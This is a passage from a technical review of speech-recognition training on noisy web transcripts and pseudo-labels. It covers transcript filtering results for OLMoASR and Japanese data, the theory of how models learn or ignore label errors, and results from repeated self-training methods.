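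OLMoASR's results are close to Whisper's. On the same 14 test sets, its 39-million-parameter model has an average WER of 20.5% (Whisper's has 20.1%), and its 769-million-parameter model has 12.8% (Whisper's has 12.4%). Its largest model reaches 12.6% when trained on 680,000 hours of English, compared with 12.1% for Whisper large-v2. On long recordings, the two smallest OLMoASR models are better than their Whisper counterparts and the largest is worse. Models trained on automatically filtered web transcripts come within half a point of Whisper on short recordings, so Whisper's accuracy evidently doesn't depend on a secret set of gold transcripts.

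Ngo and colleagues measured the effect of filtering by training the smallest model on differently filtered versions of the data. All versions had passed a check that both the speech and the text were English.

| Filter | Hours left | Average WER |
|---|---|---|
| Language check only | 2,010,447 | 37.2% |
| Without text mostly in one case | 1,367,506 | 32.4% |
| Without repeated lines | 1,207,676 | 22.7% |
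| Without repeated lines or mostly upper-case text | 1,139,722 | 21.9% |
| Without repeated lines or text mostly in one case | 944,106 | 22.6% |
| Only text that roughly agrees with a machine transcript | 908,923 | 20.7% |

The last filter derives from the 1997 method. It compares each uploaded transcript with a machine-made one for the same audio and discards the uploaded one if the two differ too much. The thresholds are loose, at a WER of 50% between the two texts for whole documents and 70% for single segments. The filter still removed a million hours, more than half the data, and this cut the model's error rate from 37.2% to 20.7%.

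A much simpler rule achieves most of the benefit. Dropping transcripts in which a line repeats the one before it lowers the WER by 14.5 points, without checking whether the remaining words are correct. Repeated lines are common in machine-made captions, and they misalign the text with the audio. An error that recurs in the same form across hundreds of thousands of hours can apparently ruin a model that tolerates many other errors.

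The lower-case filter, by contrast, raised the WER by 0.7 points. It was applied after the repeated lines and upper-case text had been removed, and it took out almost 200,000 more hours of speech. OpenAI's rules had excluded lower-case text as probably machine-made. In this test, the small model seems to have gained more from the extra speech than it lost from the poor transcripts, although a difference of 0.7 points between two training runs could be partly due to chance.

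Once the data are filtered, adding more helps little. Ngo and colleagues trained a 74-million-parameter model on subsets of the filtered data, from 50,000 to 1 million hours, while keeping the total amount of audio processed the same. Using 20 times as much distinct data lowered the average WER by only 2.1 points on short recordings and 0.6 points on long ones. They caution that the model may have been too small, or trained too briefly, to benefit from more data.

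They also compared their data with about 113,000 hours of English from academic speech collections. With the same architecture and amount of audio processed, the model trained on web data had a lower WER on short recordings, except in the longest training run, where the two models were within 0.2 points. The academic data had an advantage because it included training material from several of the test collections. The web-trained model did better on two collections that the academic data did not include, the dinner parties and a set of interviews with African American speakers. The recordings differ as well as the transcripts, so this doesn't prove that weak transcripts are as good as gold ones of the same audio. But it suggests that a developer choosing between wider variety and cleaner text may do well to choose variety.

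The OLMoASR group also trained models on the English part of YODAS, 190,000 hours of YouTube audio with a mix of manual and automatic captions. These models were worse at every size tested than the ones trained on OLMoASR's filtered data, by up to 2.7 points. Both data sets come from the open web, so variety alone doesn't make up for weaker curation.

### How strict should a filter be?

OpenAI's later Whisper large-v3 averages 11.7% on the English tests, but large-v2 generated most of the transcripts it was trained on. The most detailed study of how strictly to filter text found on the web is Japanese. Matsuura and Mimura (2026), in *Improving Large-Scale Weakly Supervised ASR by Filtering and Selection*, collected 90,000 hours of speech with text from the web, in 72 million short clips. They trained a CTC model on all the clips, used it to transcribe them, and calculated the character error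 rate (CER) between its output and the original text.

For a quarter of the clips, the two differed by 2.9% or less, so the web text was probably close to correct. But more than 3 million clips had a character error rate of 100% or more, which suggests that the text was unrelated to the speech.

When the CER is in between, it doesn't show whether the web text or the model is wrong, as in two of their examples, shown here in translation. In one clip, the web text reads "but where the knee bends", but the recording starts partway through "where". The model left out the words that weren't in the audio and wrote "are the knee bends", which gave a CER of 25%. In the other clip, the web text correctly has "sardine" and the model wrote "starting", which gave a CER of 11.5%. A filter with a threshold of 20% would discard the first clip and keep the second. A threshold of 10% would discard both, losing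 a correct transcript of a word the model still had to learn.

Matsuura and Mimura tried thresholds from 0% to 90% and continued training the same model on the clips that passed. Thresholds between 20% and 40% worked best, with a relative reduction in CER of up to 6.4% on the test sets, even though the model had already been trained on all the selected clips. At 10% and below, where the text is cleanest, the gains were small. The same pattern held after they trained the models further on gold transcripts from two of the test collections. Witbrock and Hauptmann had foreseen this problem: when a recognizer is used to filter the text, requiring close agreement leaves mostly easy speech.

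A third test set, of people talking in cafés, museums and beside roads, had no training transcripts. Matsuura and Mimura picked the 500,000 clips from their collection that sounded most like these recordings and continued training on them. With a filter threshold of 30%, this lowered the CER by another 4.0% (relative), to 35.3%. Training on random clips that had passed the same filter gave 36.7%. Using only clips on which the model and the web text agreed perfectly gave 37.9%, which was worse than skipping the step. Over the whole process, the CER on these recordings fell from 38.8% to 35.3% without any new data.

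The amount of training data still seemed to matter in Japanese. The model trained on 90,000 hours did better than Whisper's small model, which has twice as many parameters but was trained on only about 7,000 hours of Japanese. This was true even after Whisper's model had extra training on the gold transcripts of the test collections. But Whisper also had to learn dozens of other languages, which may help explain the gap.

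Filtering helped much less in Japanese than in OLMoASR, where it nearly halved the error rate. Ngo and colleagues trained each model from scratch on either filtered or unfiltered data, while Matsuura and Mimura took a model already trained on all their data and trained it further on the filtered data. The Japanese data may also have had fewer serious errors to begin with.

The type of recognizer may matter too. Matsuura and Mimura chose a CTC model partly because earlier research had found such models less prone to hallucination. OLMoASR's models, like Whisper, have a decoder, and training on transcripts full of repeated lines directly teaches the decoder to repeat itself. If this explains the difference, the unfiltered OLMoASR data should do much less harm to a CTC model. Other researchers can test this because Ngo and colleagues published the identifiers and the filtering code.

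## Why are some transcript errors ignored in training and others learned?

Whether a student model learns an error depends mainly on how often the same error occurs with similar audio. Ngo and colleagues found that repeated lines in web captions harmed OLMoASR's smallest model far more than lower-case text did.

### The most common label

Suppose a training set contains the same spoken word many times, with varying labels. Let q(y) be the share of the labels that read y, and p(y) the probability the student gives to y. The average cross-entropy loss for this word is

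L = − Σ q(y) log p(y) = − Σ q(y) log q(y) + Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)].

The first sum on the right depends only on the labels, so training can't change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. It is never negative and is zero only when p equals q. An ideal student, with unlimited data and capacity, therefore gives each word a probability equal to its share of the labels.

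But a recognizer normally outputs the most probable word, which can remove errors or multiply them. Suppose the speakers say "ferry". If 60% of the labels are "ferry" and eight wrong words make up 5% each, the ideal student gives "ferry" a probability of 0.6 and always writes it. If instead 60% of the labels are "fairy" and 40% are "ferry", the student always writes "fairy" and does worse than its labels. The table also includes a case in which most labels are wrong but the student is always right, and results for a student that picks words at random according to their probabilities.

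| Labels for a spoken "ferry" | Labels wrong | Student wrong, picking the top word | Student wrong, picking at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% "ferry", eight other words at 5% each | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| 20% "ferry", eight other words at 10% each | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| 40% "ferry", 60% "fairy" | 60% | 100% | 60% |

Sampling, which picks each word at random according to the student's probabilities, restores the noise because an ideal student's probabilities match the label shares. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that a model that samples this way can't beat the best of the sources that labeled its data. If two captioners with error rates of 5% and 20% label equal shares of the audio, the student's error rate is 12.5%. A setting called temperature (τ) covers the range between sampling and always picking the most likely word. In its usual form, it raises each probability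 to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. At τ = 0.5, the student in the table's first row is wrong about 5% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained a model on games by players rated up to 1,000, and at a temperature close to zero it played at a rating of about 1,500. A model trained on players rated up to 1,300 also reached about 1,500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass those players, which the researchers link to a lack of diversity in its data.

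Real networks can come close to the ideal. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognize handwritten digits and added 100 randomly labeled examples for every correctly labeled one. Only about 11 labels in 101 were then right, compared with about 10 if every label had been random, yet the best network was over 90% accurate. When they made some wrong labels more common than others, accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one.

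This robustness takes a lot of data. A network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Rare words in speech may never have enough examples. If a surname occurs only once in the training audio and is transcribed wrongly, there are no correct labels to outweigh the mistake.

### Scattered and systematic errors

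Transcript errors can be scattered, varying across occurrences of similar audio like the eight wrong words in the table, or systematic, recurring in the same form like "fairy". According to *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), a model can remove its sources' errors by picking its most probable outputs, as long as those errors are uncorrelated.

Web captions partly meet this condition. They come from many writers, and one may mishear a word that another mistypes and a third gets right. But captioners also share habits, such as leaving out hesitations, and many would misspell the same unfamiliar name. The decoder also receives the earlier words of the transcript as input. If these reveal a careless writer's style, the student may learn to continue with that writer's typical mistakes.

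Errors are harder for a student to ignore when its pseudo-labels come from a single teacher. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) points out that a teacher's errors are a fixed function of its input, so it makes the same mistake whenever it transcribes the same recording. Every label for that recording is therefore the same transcript, and the ideal student copies it exactly. Kumar and colleagues found that ordinary training came close to this, with the student copying nearly all of the teacher's wrong words.

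A student can still improve on a single teacher because it generalizes across recordings that are similar but not identical. For example, a teacher might transcribe "ferry" as "fairy" only when a truck is passing, which happens in one recording out of ten. A student that treats all ten recordings alike, regardless of the truck, learns "ferry". A student that can detect the truck and has enough capacity can learn to write "fairy" when there is traffic noise, as the teacher does. Because the error is scattered for the first student but systematic for the second, a more capable student may copy more of its teacher's errors.

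Accents raise the same problem, because a network can easily detect them. Lin, Li Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo2Real*, trained Whisper models on their own transcripts of English spoken with ten African accents. The small model's average word error rate fell from 54.9% to 47.2%. Keeping only the teacher's high-confidence transcripts gave 48.8%, slightly worse than using them all. For the tiny model, the same filter lowered the rate only from 89.3% to 88.7%. Lin and colleagues explain that filtering can reduce noise but can't correct a mistake that the teacher makes consistently. The filter also keeps such a mistake when the teacher is confident in it.

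### Missing words

The most direct evidence on different kinds of error comes from experiments that add them to gold transcripts. In *RNN-Transducer-based Losses for Speech Recognition on Noisy Targets*, Bataev (2025) randomly removed, replaced or added words in LibriSpeech's training transcripts. The recognizer was a transducer, a model that at each step outputs either a token or a "blank", which advances it through the audio. Trained on the original transcripts, it had a WER of 2.8% on clean test recordings.

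| Change to the training transcripts | WER at a 20% rate | WER at a 50% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Words removed | 4.7% | 80.3% |
| Words replaced by random words | 3.9% | 11.2% |
| Random words added | 4.2% | 5.3% |

With half of the words replaced, the transcripts had an error rate of about 50%, but the student made far fewer errors. Each wrong word was drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, so no single wrong word appeared nearly as often as the right one. An ideal student would have matched the 2.8%, and the remaining gap is due to limited data and imperfect training. Bataev also used gold validation transcripts to choose the best version of each model.

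The collapse at 50% removal also follows from the label distribution. If each word in a ten-word sentence has a 20% chance of removal, the complete sentence survives 10.7% of the time, and any particular version with one word missing occurs 2.7% of the time, so the complete sentence is the most common transcript. At 50%, all 1,024 possible versions are equally likely, including the empty one, so the complete sentence is no longer the most common. The transcripts still contained enough information to train a good recognizer. When Bataev changed the loss so that training could skip audio with no matching text, WER fell from 80.3% to 5.2%.

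Even a small share of missing words can make a model less accurate. *Investigation of Training Label Error Impact on RNN-T* (Chen, King and Droppo, 2021) introduced errors into the transcripts of 5,000 hours of speech recorded by Amazon's Alexa devices. When 6% of the words had errors, removing words raised the transducer's WER by 9.2% in relative terms, replacing them raised it by 3.1%, and adding words raised it by 0.4%. The replacements sounded like the original words and fitted the context, which made them more realistic than Bataev's.

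Removing 6% of the words made the student leave out about twice as many words as before, although it should do no harm in the simple calculation above. Chen, King and Droppo suggest that this happened because all removals raise the probability of the same output, the blank, while other errors are spread over about 4,000 tokens. This would matter most where the audio is unclear, because the student may divide its probability among several words, and a small increase for the blank can then make it the most likely output.

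The researchers increased the training set to 80,000 hours, but the gap between models trained with and without removals stayed about the same. In contrast, Rolnick and colleagues had found that enough data could make up for random image labels. More data brings a student closer to the distribution of its labels, so if those labels tend to omit words, the student will too.

Discarding faulty transcripts can make a model less accurate. Chen, King and Droppo removed exactly the transcripts they had altered, about 23% of the total. When the errors were replaced or added words, this raised word error rate (WER) by a relative 6% and 9% respectively, because the model lost useful speech along with the errors. When the errors were missing words, it made almost no difference.

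These results are for transducers, and other designs may behave differently. Bataev cites earlier work in which CTC models couldn't be trained at all with 50% random words added, a level his transducer tolerated well. *Learning from Flawed Data* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that ordinary CTC also failed completely on transcripts with up to 70% errors, while a version of the loss that allows for errors did not.

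### Conventions and timing

Gao and colleagues note that human transcribers usually don't write down exactly what people say. If most transcripts leave out "um", the ideal student model always leaves it out, even if a large minority include it. Whisper, for example, drops many fillers and repetitions, a style that *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes as "intended" transcription. Leaving these out is convenient for subtitles but a problem for clinicians who study hesitations.

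A student can detect a word without writing it. *UMAI* (2026) examines Qwen3-ASR, which wrote only 713 fillers on a test containing 3,072. The researchers ran the model on recorded meetings and made it follow the reference text up to each of 559 fillers. At most of these points, the model ranked the filler second or third, usually behind the word that followed the filler. In some of the network's middle layers, the filler usually ranked above that word. The omission therefore happens late in the network, as one would expect if the model had learned a convention of omitting fillers.

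A model can learn a wrong word when transcribers spell the correct one in different ways. Suppose 60% of captioners hear a name correctly but divide equally among three spellings, while 25% write the same wrong name. Each correct spelling has only 20%, so the ideal student model writes the wrong name. Punctuation and capitalization can differ between whole data sets. *On the Effects of Heterogeneous Data Sources on Speech-to-Text Foundation Models* (2024) reports that early versions of OWSM, a family of open speech models, were trained on some data sets with punctuation and others without it, and that their output format was unpredictable.

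Recognizers often output pieces of words, so they can also combine parts of different spellings. In one experiment, *From Weak Labels to Strong Results* (2025) replaced most words in the training transcripts with soundalikes or common misspellings. For "Everybody talks about happiness these days", the student output "e bod tal abou hapne thel da". The wrong spellings of a word tend to share some letters with the right one, and the student seems to have kept mainly those letters. After further training on ten minutes of accurate transcripts, it output "Ever body talks about hapines thees das". A language model then corrected every word except the last, so the student had learned the sounds much better than the spelling.

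Badly timed captions can produce errors that a model ignores or errors that it learns. If the captions are sometimes early and sometimes late, the wrong words at the edges of segments vary, and the model may learn to ignore them. If most are late by about the same amount, the model can learn to leave out the last words of every segment and to guess at words spoken before it began.

### Memorizing the noise

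A real student model can memorize individual labels because it trains on the same recordings repeatedly, unlike an ideal student with unlimited data. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020), a network was trained on small photographs, 40% of which had randomly changed labels. It first learned from the correct labels and only later memorized the wrong ones.

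*On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks* (2023) offers an explanation for why networks learn correct labels before errors. Each training example pushes the network's adjustable numbers in some direction, and correctly labeled examples of the same class push in similar directions. Early in training, their combined push cancels that of the mislabeled examples. As the network gets the correct examples right, their push weakens and the mislabeled ones begin to have an effect. Developers can therefore limit the damage by stopping training early, but *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) adds that correct labels must be a majority within each noisy class. If a teacher model nearly always misspells a name, the student model will learn the misspelling early.

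### Theories of learning from a weaker teacher

Lang and colleagues formalize the idea that a student corrects its teacher by treating similar inputs alike. They call two inputs neighbors if they are similar in some chosen sense, such as being paraphrases. Within a group of inputs with the same correct label, let α be the teacher's error rate, which must be below one half, and D the rate at which the student disagrees with the teacher. The expansion c measures how well neighbors connect the correctly labeled inputs with the mislabeled ones. If it is high, any large set of correctly labeled inputs has neighbors among a large share of the mislabeled ones. For a student that always gives neighbors the same label, and doesn't disagree with the teacher too often, the error rate E satisfies

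E ≤ D + α (1 − 3c/2).

With a teacher error of 20%, a disagreement of 10% and an expansion of 0.6, the student's error is at most 12%. A student that copied one of the teacher's mistakes would also have to mislabel that input's correctly labeled neighbors, and so would fit the training labels worse overall. Lang and colleagues call this effect pseudo-label correction.

They tested it on film reviews with a crude teacher, which called a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible" and negative if it occurred less often. The student was a simple classifier on top of a pretrained text model. On negative reviews, the expansion was about 0.85, and the student's error was 4%, compared with the teacher's 11%. On positive reviews, the expansion was about 0.50, and the student's error was 35%, slightly higher than the teacher's 33%. These are the student's worst results in five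 runs.

A second result, coverage expansion, is that the student can do well on inputs the teacher didn't label if they have enough labeled neighbors. On reviews the teacher couldn't classify, the student's error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, compared with 50% for guessing. In speech, the equivalent would be clips that developers leave out because the teacher's confidence is low.

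Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, take a geometric approach. They consider models that predict a number and measure the distance d between two models by their average squared difference. Their main result is

d(student, truth) ≤ d(teacher, truth) − d(student, teacher).

The student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit, which is the amount by which the student fails to match the teacher. If the teacher's squared error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.03, the student's error is at most 0.07. Training selects the function closest to the teacher from all those the student can learn. The proof treats this as dropping a perpendicular from the teacher onto the set of those functions. The truth lies in the same set, so the angle at the student between the teacher and the truth is at least 90 degrees, and the inequality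 follows from Pythagoras' theorem.

The proof requires a truth that the student can represent and a convex set of functions, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in it. The result doesn't guarantee any gain for a poorly trained student, which may disagree with its teacher for no good reason. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the approach to KL divergence and to classification with several classes, which is closer to how recognizers learn.

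Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study simple models and find three ways for a student to win. One is to smooth out a teacher that has fitted the noise in its own training data. In their linear model, developers prevent such overfitting with a penalty λ on large coefficients, and a student trained the same way can win only if the teacher's penalty is too small:

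λ < σ² d / n,

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the teacher's labels, d the number of input features and n the number of its training examples. With a variance of 1, 500 features and 2,000 examples, the threshold is 0.25.

Even if the teacher has the ideal penalty, a student can outperform it when pretraining has already directed the student towards features that matter for the task. The third way is to combine skills. The teacher learns only an easy, task-specific part of the problem, while the student has already learned a hard, general part in pretraining. After one training step on the teacher's labels, the student has both parts, but too much training on these labels could erase the hard one. In speech recognition, a student might learn from the teacher how to spell a bank's product names, having learned in pretraining how to transcribe speech from a bad phone line.

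A student may be able to outperform its teacher even when it can copy the teacher's errors. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2025) analyze a linear student that fits every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. As the data grow, the teacher's accuracy approaches that of random guessing. The student still becomes nearly perfect if it has enough examples labeled by the teacher, but with too few, its accuracy also falls to chance.

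### Do the theories apply to speech?

A recognizer plausibly meets some of these assumptions. It usually gives the same output when another speaker repeats a word or a little noise is added, and common words have many correctly labeled neighbors. Names that the teacher always gets wrong have no correctly labeled neighbors, so pseudo-label correction can't help with them. "Ferry" and "fairy" are also a problem because they sound similar enough to be neighbors but need different labels.

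*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* notes that Charikar and colleagues' convexity assumption holds if developers train only the last linear layer of a pretrained network. Developers of recognizers usually train many layers, so the assumption generally fails. A good student can probably come close to representing the truth, and a finite-data version of the theorem allows for a small shortfall. Moniri and Hassani's formulas are for random inputs that follow a bell curve, so their mechanisms are more useful for explaining a recognizer's error rate than for predicting it.

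A larger difficulty is that these theories cover models that predict one number or label per input, whereas a transcript is a long sequence. Suppose a teacher gets 15% of words wrong, independently of one another. About 96% of its 20-word transcripts then contain an error, so if the label is the whole transcript, the teacher's error rate is far above the one half that Lang and colleagues allow. Applying the theory to each word separately avoids this high error rate, but the words aren't separate examples, because the decoder predicts each one partly from those before it. An early mistake can therefore lead to others, and none of these theories accounts for that.

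## How does repeated self-training improve a recognizer?

A student that makes fewer errors than its teacher can also write better pseudo-labels. In repeated self-training, developers make the student the next teacher and train again. Most versions follow these steps:

1. Train a recognizer on gold transcripts.
2. Use it, often together with a language model (LM), to transcribe audio that has no transcripts.
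3. Discard the transcripts that are probably bad.
4. Train a student on the gold transcripts and the remaining pseudo-labels, usually with distortions added to the audio.
5. Make the student the new teacher and return to step 2, until the error rate on a gold-transcribed validation set stops falling.

The gold transcripts stay the same throughout, and all the other training text comes from the model or its predecessors.

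### One round

Kahn and colleagues did one round of self-training. Their best system used five teachers, trained on the same 100 hours of gold transcripts but from different random starting weights. Every teacher labeled all the new audio, and in each pass through the data the student received the label of a randomly chosen teacher. With a language model, the student had a word error rate (WER) of 5.79% on clean speech. This closed 59.3% of the gap between the baseline and the gold-trained student, compared with 41.8% when there was only one teacher. Five teachers don't always make the same mistake on a recording, so some errors that would be systematic with one teacher become scattered.

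Their first filter targeted two common faults of encoder-decoder models, which sometimes repeat a phrase many times or stop transcribing before the speech ends. It removed labels in which a sequence of four tokens recurred more than twice, and recordings for which the search found no complete transcript. A second filter ranked the remaining labels by the teacher's average log probability per token. On clean audio, dropping the worst 10% worked best and lowered the student's WER by 5.2% (relative) compared with no filtering. On noisy audio, dropping 60% worked best and lowered WER by 22.7%. Stricter filters produced cleaner labels but worse students, because they removed too much audio.

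### Repeating the loop

*Iterative Pseudo-Labeling for Speech Recognition* (Xu, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of repeating self-training. The first was to label all the audio and train a new model from scratch, three times over. The second was to keep training the same model and replace its pseudo-labels every ten passes through the data, up to 80 times. *Momentum Pseudo-Labeling for Semi-Supervised Speech Recognition* (Higuchi, Moritz and colleagues, 2021) compared four rounds of labeling with a method in which the teacher changes slightly after every training step.

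The table shows WER without a language model at test time. All the models started from 100 hours of gold audiobook transcripts. The test data was noisy audiobooks in the first three rows and TED talks in the last.

| Unlabeled audio | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Frequent or continuous relabeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 860 hours of audiobooks (Xu, Likhomanenko and colleagues) | 27.76% | 17.1% | 15.8% | 15.09% | – | 10.69% |
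| About 55,000 hours of audiobooks (Xu, Likhomanenko and colleagues) | 27.76% | 16.3% | 12.9% | 10.95% | – | 7.90% |
| 860 hours of audiobooks (Higuchi and colleagues) | 32.4% | 25.6% | 23.2% | 21.9% | 20.7% | 18.1% |
| 450 hours of TED talks (Higuchi and colleagues) | 33.2% | 26.3% | 23.5% | 22.2% | 21.3% | 17.6% |

The first round brings the largest gain in every row. In the first row, it lowers WER by 10.7 points, while the third round lowers it by only 0.7. Frequent relabeling reaches a much lower WER than the last separate round without needing more computing time. In the first row, three rounds from scratch took four days, and the continuously trained model reached the same WER in 0.7 days.

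Chen and colleagues isolated the benefit of fresh labels by training the same network in two ways. Their baseline had a phone error rate of 16.83% on the development set (a phone is a single speech sound). Further training on labels that the baseline produced once for all the audio lowered the rate to 13.68%. When the network instead relabeled each small batch just before training on it, the rate fell to 11.51%, even though the one-time labels had the small advantage of coming from a more thorough search.

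In noisy student training, developers change the filter and the distortions from one round to the next. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Noisy Student Training for Automatic Speech Recognition*, trained six models in succession, starting with 100 hours of gold transcripts and adding 860 hours of unlabeled audio. At first, they gave the students only the labels with the highest confidence scores, then relaxed this threshold each round until the last student trained on all the pseudo-labeled data. They also masked longer stretches of audio in later rounds. The first model had a WER of 5.5% on clean test recordings and 16.9% on noisy ones. The best student had 4.5% and 9.5%, or 4.2% and 8.6% with a language model. A faster schedule with two rounds of students gave worse results for the same amount of pseudo-labeled data.

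### Teachers that change gradually

If the student's current version writes all the labels, a bad training step immediately affects the next labels. One remedy is a teacher whose weights are a moving average of the student's. After each step, Higuchi and colleagues update the teacher's weights φ from the student's weights ξ:

φ ← αφ + (1 − α)ξ.

With α = 0.99977, a value used in one experiment, the teacher's weights from 3,000 steps earlier still make up about half of its current weights. The labels therefore hardly change when the student is briefly disturbed, but they gradually reflect its lasting improvements.

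Manohar, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2021) point out in *Kaizen* that the moving-average method includes the other two as special cases. A teacher that never changes gives a single round of labeling, and a teacher that the student replaces at fixed intervals gives iterative pseudo-labeling. They tested all three on British videos, with 10 hours of gold transcripts and 75,000 hours of unlabeled audio. One round gave a WER of 25.5%, iterative labeling 23.4%, and the moving average 22.7%. A model trained on 650 hours of gold transcripts had a WER of 22.4%, but it used an older network design. When the student used that design too, the moving average gave 26.8%, so the method came close to gold transcripts partly because its network was better.

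A remedy that uses fewer computing resources is to store labels and reuse them. *SlimIPL* (Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues, 2020) keeps a cache of up to 1,000 batches of audio with pseudo-labels. The student trains on a random batch from the cache, and one time in ten the current model then labels a new batch to replace it. The cached labels therefore come from many earlier versions of the model. In the paper's comparison, the cache and a moving average worked about equally well.

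### Why a model can learn from its own output

A model shouldn't be able to learn much by imitating itself. Suppose it draws a transcript y at random according to its own probabilities and then trains on it. The average change that training makes is proportional to

Σ p(y | X) ∇ log p(y | X) = ∇ Σ p(y | X) = ∇ 1 = 0,

where the sum covers all possible transcripts and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which training moves the network's weights. The individual changes cancel out because the probabilities always add up to one. If the model instead trains on its most probable transcript, it becomes more confident in what it would have written anyway. For the model to improve, either the labels must contain something that its own output lacks, or the student must face a different task from the teacher.

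Xu, Likhomanenko and colleagues tested repeated self-training with 100 hours of audio with gold transcripts and 360 hours of unlabeled audio. Word error rate (WER) fell sharply when they used a language model to help generate the pseudo-labels and trained the student on distorted audio. With only one of these techniques, the model learned noticeably more slowly, and with neither, the unlabeled audio brought no benefit.

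Other groups have found gains without using a language model or distorting the unlabeled audio. Kahn and colleagues' student beat its teacher under these conditions, with no distortion of the transcribed audio either. But this student started from random weights, so it wasn't simply training on its own predictions. Chen and colleagues continued training the same network and lowered its phone error rate from 16.83% to 12.77%. They did distort the gold-transcribed recordings, and they used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Dropout also makes the student's task harder than the teacher's, but Xu, Likhomanenko and colleagues used it too, so it doesn't fully explain why the results differ.

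### The language model's contribution

A language model can correct a label that makes no sense, and the student then learns from the correction. When Kahn and colleagues tested their student on clean development recordings without a language model, its word error rate was 12.27% if the teacher had labeled the audio alone and 9.55% if a language model had helped with the labels. The baseline's rate was 14.00%, so the language model accounted for about 60% of the drop to 9.55%.

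The word error rate (WER) of the labels doesn't fully predict the student's WER. A simpler search with the same language model produced labels with a WER of 12.15% instead of 8.25%, but the student trained on them had a WER of only 9.73%. Most of the additional errors were apparently ones that students don't easily learn.

Xu, Baevski and colleagues (2020) give a more extreme example in *Self-training and Pre-training are Complementary for Speech Recognition*. They pretrained a wav2vec 2.0 model on 53,000 hours of audiobooks and fine-tuned it on ten minutes of gold transcripts. On noisy test recordings, its WER was 38.7% by itself and 8.6% with a language model. The two models together then labeled the 53,000 hours. A new encoder-decoder student trained on these labels absorbed much of the language model's knowledge. Its WER was 6.5% without any language model, lower than that of the combination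 that produced its labels.

Such gains can be misleading if the language model was trained on the correct text of the unlabeled audio, because a company that transcribes customer calls, for example, has no such text. LibriSpeech's speakers read from public-domain books, and the standard text collection for LibriSpeech language models includes many of the same books. Kahn and colleagues removed 997 books to avoid this overlap. Xu, Likhomanenko and colleagues measured its effect by training two language models, one on text that included books read in the unlabeled audio and one on text without them. The student's WER on noisy development recordings was 10.19% with the first model and 10.80% with the second.

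A language model can also bias the labels towards language unlike the target speech. Higuchi and colleagues used a language model trained on audiobook text to help with a single round of labeling. For audiobooks, this raised the recovery (the share of the gap to gold-trained performance that the student closes) from 45% to 67% on clean recordings. For TED talks, recovery rose only from 36% to 49%. Their moving-average method had a recovery of 76% on TED talks without a language model.

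### Does self-training work without a language model?

SlimIPL is a good test of how much self-training depends on a language model, because its labels are the most probable letter at each time step. The model uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC), so it has no decoder that could act as a language model. The next table gives Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues' results on LibriSpeech's test recordings, which were also transcribed without a language model.

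| Gold transcripts | Model | WER, clean | WER, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | Before self-training | 32.6% | 52.4% |
| 10 hours | After self-training | 11.4% | 14.7% |
| 100 hours | Before self-training | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| 100 hours | After self-training | 3.8% | 7.5% |

In *Continuous Soft Pseudo-Labeling in ASR*, Likhomanenko, Collobert and colleagues report that a model of the same design trained on gold transcripts for all 960 hours had error rates of 2.7% on clean speech and 6.8% on noisy speech. Starting from 100 transcribed hours, self-training therefore closed 69% of the gap to that model on clean speech and 93% on noisy speech. Large gains evidently don't require a language model.

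These results are better than those of the earlier iterative method, which did use a language model for labeling. With 100 hours of gold transcripts, that method had a WER of 10.3% on noisy speech, compared with slimIPL's 7.5%. But slimIPL's network also divides time more finely and outputs letters instead of pieces of words, so the comparison doesn't prove that the language model did harm.

The method also works on telephone conversations. Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues started with 300 hours of Switchboard calls with gold transcripts and added 2,000 hours of unlabeled calls from Fisher, a similar collection. On CallHome, a harder set of calls, WER fell from 19.3% to 14.2%. A model trained on gold transcripts from both collections had a WER of 11.4%, so self-training closed about 65% of the gap.

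### Harder audio for the student

If the labels contain no outside knowledge about language, most of the improvement has to come from the difference between the teacher's input and the student's. The teacher transcribes the original recording, and the student has to produce the same transcript from a distorted copy. The usual distortion, SpecAugment, blanks out random frequency bands and short stretches of time. If it blanks out most of the word "ferry", for example, the student has to infer the word from the remaining sound and the surrounding words. The student can later do the same when real noise covers a word, including in recordings that the teacher got wrong.

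Experiments support this explanation. When Chen and colleagues stopped distorting the unlabeled audio, their network's phone error rate rose from 11.51% to 12.77%. When Higuchi and colleagues trained without SpecAugment, the recovery on LibriSpeech fell from 64% to 40% on clean recordings and from 81% to 48% on noisy ones. They compared models trained with SpecAugment to gold-trained models that also used it, and models trained without it to gold-trained models that didn't, so the drop isn't just the loss of SpecAugment's ordinary benefit. Park and colleagues found that longer masks worked better in later rounds, when the student had more labeled audio to learn from.

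### New voices, larger students and pretraining

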